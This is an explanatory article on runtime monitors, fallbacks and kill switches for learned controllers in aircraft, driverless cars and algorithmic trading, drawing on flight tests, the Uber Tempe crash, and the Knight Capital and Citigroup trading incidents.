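The safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves but never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Twenty-one flights are too few to show that the learned controllers rarely fail, so the case for safety depended on the trips and on the pilots, who had to be ready to take over at any moment. In a later experiment, the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts on eight flights, DefenseScoop reported.

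A well-behaved controller may seldom come near a limit, so flying it does little to test the monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for planned flights in which a neural network would follow a lead aircraft, therefore adds tests with a scripted controller, which can be written to head straight for a limit. The analysis requires the monitor to cope only with "reasonable" manoeuvres by the lead aircraft, so the guarantee depends on how the lead pilot flies.

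A safety trip is abrupt. Gray called the experience "disconcerting", because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on the X-62A that blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. A computer keeps predicting where that turn would take the aircraft and how much margin, h, it would leave. The fallback's share of control, λ, is e^(−βh), where β sets how sharply the fallback takes over. If h is in seconds and β is 1, the fallback has 5% of the control at three seconds of margin, 37% at one second, and 100% at zero.

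In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft never crossed the altitude or position limits, but it slightly exceeded the g-force limits because the researchers had used a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds to commands. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted back and forth. The system also began intervening quite far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less control near the limits, but chose not to.

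These flights were a demanding test of the filter against a hostile human, but they did not test it against a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested an earlier filter from the same line of work with a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in simulation.

### Checking a plan when nobody trusts the fallback

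Classic Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is difficult for complicated vehicles. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement with a design they call black-box Simplex. The monitor checks only the commands that the main controller and the fallback propose, so it needs no information about how either one works.

At every step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback proposes a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere safe. The monitor simulates the plan using a model of the vehicle. If the vehicle would stay safe throughout the plan and indefinitely afterwards, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, the monitor discards the plan and carries out the next command from the last plan it approved.

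Ignoring the delay, suppose the same drone is flying at 20 metres per second. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the drone moves two metres between checks, and it needs 40 metres to brake. At 43 metres from the boundary, the main controller proposes to keep going. The drone could fly to 41 metres and then brake with a metre to spare, so the monitor accepts this plan and stores it. At the next check, the main controller again proposes to keep going. That would take the drone to 39 metres, too close to stop in time, so the monitor rejects the new plan and uses the stored one. The drone brakes and stops one metre inside the boundary.

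The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces a plan only with another safe one, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. This proof of safety requires the monitor and its model of the vehicle to be correct, but not the main controller or the fallback.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback used the neural networks that compress ACAS Xu's advice, and these networks suit encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, three times the threshold for a near mid-air collision.

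| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the tests with three and 15 aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe and the monitor corrected them. With four aircraft, the networks were safe but took needlessly wide detours. The monitor let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes while keeping them more than 1,500 feet apart. In the 15-aircraft test, the aircraft circled as if on a roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed.

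The simulation left out sensor errors and wind. Mehmood and colleagues included such uncertainty in a simpler test with seven robots, where a laptop could calculate the possible positions in about two milliseconds. The aircraft needed more computing. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 one after another would be less than four times faster than real time. At that speed, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but a quarter turn at three degrees per second takes 30 seconds. A real system would need faster code or more processors. Too little computing power would not make the system unsafe, but the aircraft would spend their time following old plans instead of going where they were meant to go.

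### What handing over costs

Every false alarm reduces availability, the share of time a system delivers its normal service. If a traffic signal's conflict monitor trips wrongly once a year and a technician takes three hours to restore the signal, the signal is still available 99.97% of the time. But in a city with 1,000 such signals, false alarms would set nearly three junctions a day flashing red. An FAA-sponsored report on ground collision avoidance for light aircraft recommends that regulators make sure unsafe behaviour is very unlikely while also limiting nuisance activations. These aims conflict because a monitor that acts earlier has more margin for error but raises more false alarms.

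A cautious monitor also restricts the system when nothing is wrong. On a site 200 metres wide, a 50-metre margin on each side leaves the drone only the middle 100 metres at full speed. If it never flies faster than 10 metres per second, it needs a margin of only 15 metres and can use 170. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes research that cuts unnecessary handovers by letting the safe controller pass information to the main one. This does not weaken the guarantee as long as information flows only in that direction. If the trusted part relies on information from the untrusted one, engineers have to show that it stays safe when that information is wrong.

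The fallback can also be dangerous. Florida normally requires a yellow light between green and red, but *Chapter 3 Signals*, from the state's transport department, allows a conflict monitor to switch a junction to flashing at any time. A driver may therefore see a green light turn straight to flashing red and brake hard in front of someone who does not expect it.

Auto GCAS has a similar weakness, since pulling up to miss the ground could put a fighter in the path of another aircraft. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL's engineers developed a companion system that avoids other aircraft, with nine escape manoeuvres, and combined the two so that neither would steer the aircraft into the danger the other was avoiding. The combined system did well in flight tests in 2017, but AFRL later reported that it could not enter service without a fast, encrypted data link between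 aircraft. The fallback also has to suit the vehicle. A heavily loaded cargo plane may not be able to climb over a mountain, and Burns suggested that turning away might work better.

Some systems have no safe state to retreat to. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, as the Waymo near the Golden Gate Bridge did. The simulated F-16s started with a plan to circle forever, which was safe because they never ran out of fuel. In reality, circling only gives someone time to intervene, and that person may not be ready.

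Whether a system has a safe state also determines what its monitor should do when its data are unreliable. A conflict monitor can set the lights flashing in that case, because a flashing junction is usually tolerable. Auto GCAS instead intervenes only when it is reasonably certain that intervening won't make things worse, because a competent pilot is normally flying. Neither choice would be safe for an airliner with a learned controller and no pilot. Its fallback would have to find an airport and land, so it would no longer be simple.

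## Monitoring a machine-learning component

A drone's monitor can get the drone's position from satellite navigation, but a monitor that keeps a driverless car from hitting people usually depends on a trained model to find them. The car's main controller relies on the same model. If the model misses a pedestrian, the controller plans to drive on. The monitor approves the plan even though it calculates correctly, because its data omit the pedestrian too.

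Bloomfield and Rushby explain the problem by dividing a system's model of the world into two parts. The domain model describes how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking, and engineers can write it by hand and check it. The local model describes what is currently around the car, including the road layout, other vehicles and pedestrians. A monitor needs both, because even a perfect domain model doesn't help if the local model omits a pedestrian.

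### Guards with and without machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards (the monitors and the fallbacks they trigger) use no machine learning for perception or action. The drone is assuredly guarded because conventional navigation equipment can detect that it is leaving its airspace and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. They call a system "unassuredly guarded" if its guards depend on machine learning, usually for perception. Such a guard can fail even if it applies the Simplex switching rule correctly, because its description of the road may be false.

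Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what the system has to do. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to share the road with other traffic, but not to run on its own isolated track.

On ordinary roads, the obvious guard without machine learning is automatic emergency braking. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a simple calculation determines when to brake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could provide strong assurance for such a system under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. But it brakes harshly, sometimes for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. It also does nothing about other hazards. One US study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking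 prevented no sideways collisions at junctions.

In the last second before a collision, a car can do little except brake or swerve, so a guard only has to choose between a few responses. Some engineers argue from this that the variety of crashes matters less than it seems, but the guard still has to detect danger from any direction.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer that does use machine learning. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only an obstruction and would stop the car abruptly. The middle layer, a separate safety system, would also detect an unidentified obstruction, but earlier, and could change lanes as a precaution. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because the emergency brake provides the assurance. It only has to make emergency stops rare enough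 for passengers and other drivers to tolerate, and modest evidence can support that claim.

### The Uber collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away.

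| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
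| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its past positions. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it never detected that the woman was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings.

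Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software's model of the road showed nothing in the car's path, so a monitor that checked the car's actions against that model would have approved them. The car still had room to stop when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, about 50 metres away. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly it could build up, so a stop from 44.6 mph would have taken about 42 metres. By the time the software detected the emergency, she was about 22 metres away.

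The software then waited for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to confirm the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but she had been looking down towards her phone. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

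The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which used a separate radar and camera. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Volvo's system may also have used machine learning to recognise pedestrians, as some such systems do, but it detected them independently of Uber's system. The car lacked that independent protection when it crashed. Afterwards, Uber kept Volvo's braking on and changed its own software to remember an object's past positions.

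### Three kinds of monitor for a runway detector

If engineers can't give the monitor independent information about the environment, they can monitor the trained model for signs that it is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into three kinds and tests one of each on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

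An operational design domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions its developers designed the model for. Here it used the aircraft's position and orientation, which ordinary sensors can measure. For example, the aircraft had to be within three nautical miles of the runway and banked by no more than ten degrees. Engineers can check such rules line by line. But the monitor misses every mistake the model makes under permitted conditions, and it can enforce only the conditions it can measure. It could not enforce the domain's exclusion of fog and rain because it had no weather data.

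An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues' version measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected an image if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images. Such a monitor rejects strange-looking images even if the network would have handled them correctly. It misses images that contain something unfamiliar but have ordinary brightness and colour, as well as ordinary images that the network gets wrong.

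An out-of-model-scope monitor checks values inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded the range of values in the last layer when the network correctly found a runway in training. In use, the monitor rejects any detection whose values fall outside that range. It checks for signs of actual errors, so it rejects fewer good images. However, an input that causes the network to make an error can also produce normal-looking values, because the values come from the network being checked.

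The researchers trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, marked one where there was none, or drew a box that did not match the runway closely enough. The network got 20.2% of the test images wrong.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) |
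|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operational design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors caught mostly different errors, and together they caught about half of the network's errors. But they also rejected images that the network had got right, which made up 31.1% of all images. In total they rejected about 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Among the images that got through, the error rate was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% for all images. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have at the same rate.

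The out-of-distribution monitor did much better when the researchers degraded the images. With heavy noise, the network got 81.6% of images wrong, and the monitor rejected every image. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors. In moderate fog, the out-of-distribution monitor caught three quarters of the errors but also rejected most of the images the network had read correctly. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare, and fog was outside the stated domain. The monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors caused by moderate frosted-glass blur.

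Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose a small network and simple monitors to illustrate their classification, so a better network and better monitors would surely improve the figures. However, a better network also creates a difficulty.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network makes one error in 10,000 frames. Its monitor detects 95% of errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct frames. In a million frames there are 100 errors, of which the monitor catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 correct frames. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

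95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%,

or fewer than one in 100. At ten frames a second, there would be a false alarm about every ten seconds. If developers improved the network until it made one error in a million frames, and the monitor stayed the same, only about one alarm in 10,500 would be real. To make half the alarms real for the original network, they would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

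The runway experiment avoids this problem only because its network made errors so often. If the three monitors performed equally well on a network that made one error in 10,000 images, about one alarm in 8,000 would indicate a real error.

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause one in the next. Three false alarms in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the one in a million frames expected if they were independent and occurred in 1% of frames. Waiting also delays the response to a real hazard. Uber used a one-second delay to reduce false alarms, and the car covered about 19 metres during it.

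The monitor also misses 5% of the errors. One frame in 200,000 is therefore wrong without an alarm, or about one every five and a half hours at ten frames a second. Most of these errors are harmless if the next frame is correct. But the rate is still far above one failure in a billion hours, and engineers would have to show how many consecutive wrong frames the rest of the system can tolerate.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

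A guard without machine learning can also reject too much. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses lidar and conventional geometry to detect obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. Its developers proved that it detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance, and used this to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the guard has no information about lanes, so it may trigger an emergency stop for an obstacle beside the road.

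*Synergistic Simplex* lets the guard use the network's lane detection to decide how to respond. If the obstacle is in the car's own lane, the guard brakes as before. If it is in the next lane, the guard only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles farther away. Safety standards normally forbid a trusted component to rely on outputs that nobody can verify. The researchers argue that it is acceptable here because lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's output. They forbid the guard to use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because a faulty processing step that erased an obstacle from the data could cause both the detector and the guard to miss it.

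The guarantee is that if only the obstacle detector fails, the car remains as safe as it was under the earlier design. The outcome is worse if lane detection fails as well. Suppose a lane error causes an unsafe action half the time, and an unguarded missed obstacle does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that a lane error misleads the guard 20% of the time. If both functions fail, the chance of an unsafe action is 95% without a guard, 50% with the earlier guard and

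0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 59%

with the new one.

The researchers accept this because a car that loses track of its lane is already in danger, just as it would be if its brakes failed. The comparison is generous, since engineers can test brakes and estimate their failure rate by conventional means. The two functions are also independent only in a narrow sense, because both read the same sensors and low sun could mislead both at once. The proof assumes that sensors never fail and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the car's path.

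In simulation, the researchers made the network miss an obstacle in the next lane. With the earlier design, the car finished its route in one run out of ten because the guard kept stopping it. With the new design, it finished seven out of ten. Neither design led to a collision. An unguarded car finished every run, in about 10.5 seconds instead of 15. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car hit it every time, while the car stopped safely with either guarded design.

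In a separate simulator, the researchers tested sending information the other way, from the guard to the main system. In 29 of 39 runs, the main system planned a new route around the obstacle and finished instead of stopping. The researchers have not yet tested both directions together in one car.

### Where an independent physical check exists

The most useful evidence about a trained model comes from a source that does not share its errors, such as the exact surveyed coordinates of a runway's corners. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) uses these coordinates to check a neural network that marks the four corners in a camera image. The marks give eight numbers, two for each corner. Software then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marks. Position and orientation take only six numbers, and the two extra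 numbers allow a check, because four badly placed marks will seldom fit any possible view of the runway. Satellite navigation receivers detect faulty satellites in the same way.

The software divides each mismatch by the error the network expects, then squares and adds the results. If the network's estimates of its own errors are accurate, the chance that this sum exceeds s without any fault is e^(−s/2). A threshold of 18.4 therefore gives one false alarm in 10,000 images. If the real errors are twice as large as the network estimates, the sum becomes four times too large, and the false alarm rate rises to

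e^(−18.4/8) = 10%.

According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), overconfident estimates of this kind can cause so many alerts that the system becomes unusable.

The check can't detect mistakes that are consistent with each other. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the four marks are consistent but give the wrong aircraft position. With four corners, the method covers a fault in only one. If inertial sensors supply the aircraft's orientation, only its three position coordinates remain unknown, and the same four corners can cover two faults. Extra points, such as the markings at the runway threshold, also help.

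Bruvik and colleagues also calculate a protection level, a limit on the position error that should hold even if a fault goes undetected. If it exceeds what is safe for the landing, the pilots have to use other instruments. The calculation requires the probability that the network misplaces a corner. Neural networks have no historical fault records comparable to those for satellite navigation, so the researchers assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability. Glare that hides two corners at once would violate that assumption.

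Other physical checks settle part of a question and leave the rest to the model.

| What the model reports | Independent check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's position | Satellite navigation, inertial sensors, surveyed runway | Errors that affect several sources together |
| An obstacle ahead | Radar or lidar | Whether it is a cardboard box or a concrete block |
| A traffic light's position | A detailed map | Its colour |
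| A pedestrian about to cross | Radar or lidar, for position and speed | What the person will do next |

A traffic signal's conflict monitor can measure the voltage on each lamp, but a passing car usually has only its camera to tell red from green, and no instrument measures a pedestrian's intentions.

For such questions, engineers can still check whether the model's answers are consistent over time. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend perception systems that keep predicting what the sensors should detect next and treat a large error as a warning. If a vehicle that the car has been following suddenly vanishes, the system should consider that something unseen is blocking the view, and slow down or change lanes. This check would have raised a warning in Tempe, where the system changed its classification of the woman several times in about a second. It would also flag harmless changes in classification,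 so engineers would still have to decide how often the car may brake unnecessarily.

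## Order limits, kill switches and market halts in algorithmic trading

A trading program is easier to guard than a driverless car because it acts only by sending short messages that give a share, a price, a quantity and whether to buy or sell. The firm can check the numbers in each message with simple arithmetic before sending it, without a camera or trained model.

Regulators rely on such checks instead of certifying the code. Certification would be difficult because firms change their programs far more often than manufacturers change an autopilot. Nobody can write a specification for a correct trade either, since profit does not reliably show whether a trade was sensible. A program's effects also depend on how other programs react to its orders, which no test outside the market can fully reproduce.

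Order limits can limit a trading program's losses however bad its code is. If a firm caps the program's holdings at $10 million and can sell them before prices fall by more than 10%, it loses at most $1 million on those holdings. But a cap on holdings doesn't limit losses from repeated trades. A faulty program might repeatedly buy 1,000 shares at $10.05 and sell them at $10.00. It would never hold more than $10,050 of shares, but at ten rounds a second it would lose $1.8 million an hour. Firms therefore also limit the price, size and number of orders.

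### One order on its way to the market

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 500,000 shares priced at €20 each, €10 million in total. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the broker's program splits the sale (the parent order) into 1,000 child orders of 500 shares each and sends them out over the day.

In the US, the broker would have to follow Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers any broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.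 The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so the pension fund's own checks cannot replace them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It lists each check but lets the firm set the numbers. The limits below are hypothetical values for the pension fund's sale.

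| Check | What it blocks | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Prices too far from the market | No sale below €19.40 |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much | €50,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | 2,500 shares |
| Maximum messages | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 100 a second |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating | 1,200 executions, then off until a designated person restarts it |
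| Market and credit limits | Orders that put too much of the firm's money at risk | €12 million |

If a fault makes the program lose count of what it has sold and keep selling, each child order is still worth only €10,000 and passes the checks on price, value and volume. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). This check would refuse the 1,001st child order because it would take the total above the parent order.

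While the orders go out, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor them in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after an event. If they find a fault, they can use the kill switch, which must be able to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. According to ESMA, one decision should be enough to do this. The firm must also know which program, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. The kill switch does not reverse completed trades, so if the program has sold 800,000 shares, the broker still has to buy back 300,000 at whatever they now cost.

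Exchanges apply their own limits to the orders they receive. For most of the day, US exchanges do not allow trades in a large company's shares at more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. All US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index drops 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. Regulators approved these rules after a crash in May 2010, and the 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

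### Testing by the firms themselves

RTS 6 also requires a firm to test a new or substantially changed program before using it. Conformance testing checks that the program works correctly with the exchange's system for matching buyers and sellers and reads the exchange's data properly. Because a program can pass these checks and still trade badly, the firm must also test that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must run these tests in an environment that is separate from live trading and may belong to the firm, an exchange or a vendor. The program then goes live with preset limits on its orders, its positions, and the number of instruments and exchanges it can trade on.

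Each year the firm assesses itself against the rules. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must also show that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks, and firms generally introduced new trading programs slowly, sometimes with small pilot trades. Testing was weaker, as some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought their programs relied on the vendor's simulations. In some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the programs to challenge how they traded. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls*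 (2025) records that the regulator required two of the ten firms to give formal assurances of improvement.

A 2024 review by ESMA and other EU regulators found that most firms had built order limits into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. Weak limits matter more than weak simulation, because the limits have to work when testing has missed a fault.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

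Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router, the program that split parent orders into child orders, cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no setting in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

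From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its count no longer worked. Staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven working servers, where the flag then switched on Power Peg too.

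In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

The best place to stop the excess orders was the router's exit. Knight had checks at earlier stages, before the fault, but did not adequately compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Counting outgoing orders against the parent orders, as ESMA now expects, would have blocked the excess almost at once.

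A capital limit would also have worked. The unmatched trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have tripped within a second or so. People would have been much slower. Knight's monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy, and staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Even if someone had disconnected it after five minutes, Knight would already have had about $740 million of unwanted positions at that rate.

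Exchange price bands could have helped with only some of the 154 stocks. In 75 of them, Knight made up more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In stocks that moved less, a 5% band would not have stopped Knight's trading.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that it complied. Its reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. SEC (2013) reported that Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement case under the rule.

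### Citigroup, May 2022

Knight had a limit that could not block orders, and traders at Citigroup's London business could click past most of their limits. On 2 May 2022 one trader there meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the bank's systems handled the order.

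The trader checked one field that should have shown the total value. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode with one click before confirming a final message that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion.

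| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sale over the day, so only $1.4 billion had traded when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. That was 0.3% of the basket but 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid fines of £61.6 million.

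A hard block on total value would have rejected the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had not adopted it. London had a soft block on the total, at $100 million. It could not calculate the total because market data were missing, so it displayed a warning about this, which the trader could override like the others. A check that cannot complete its calculation should reject the order, just as a traffic signal's conflict monitor sets the lights flashing when its data are unreliable.

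A loose limit would have been enough. Even a mistaken $3.9 billion basket, sold on the same schedule, would have traded at roughly a fiftieth of the pace, giving staff hours to find the error.

Monitoring by staff added little. One desk, which was covering for absent colleagues, did not act on 284 alerts about large orders while it phoned other desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

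This incident prompted ESMA's briefing. The briefing says that a block is not hard if traders or their desk can override it, and that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order. It recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report's finding that it sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, during 13 minutes of rapidly falling prices. In that time, long-term sellers as a group sold 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

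At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. Stop Logic pauses trading if the waiting stop orders would carry the price beyond a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders. Some selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices stabilised.

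CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but slides from the SEC (2010) and the CFTC also date the rebound to the pause. The selling program kept running after the pause, until 2:51, while the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore helped by giving buyers time to return, without anyone having to find or fix the selling program.

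It covered only CME's market. Over the next few minutes, some shares traded for a penny because the only offers to buy left were placeholders that dealers had never expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades. Duffy (2010), CME's chairman, told the US Senate that CME had not cancelled any of its trades.

A five-second pause suited a market that was only temporarily short of buyers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. A halt can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day in use, investors rushed to sell before the next limit, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities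 withdrew the rule that night.

### When a trained model chooses the orders

These limits apply to a neural network in the same way as to any other program because, like the runtime monitors on aircraft, they check a command regardless of what chose it. They are easier to build than those monitors because a firm has an exact record of the orders it has sent. ESMA describes firms that use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human involved.

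ESMA says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. It also argues that a firm's programs should be explainable because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of them. Staff can learn what a neural network trades, what data it uses and what limits it has, but it may be impossible for anyone to explain why it made a particular trade.

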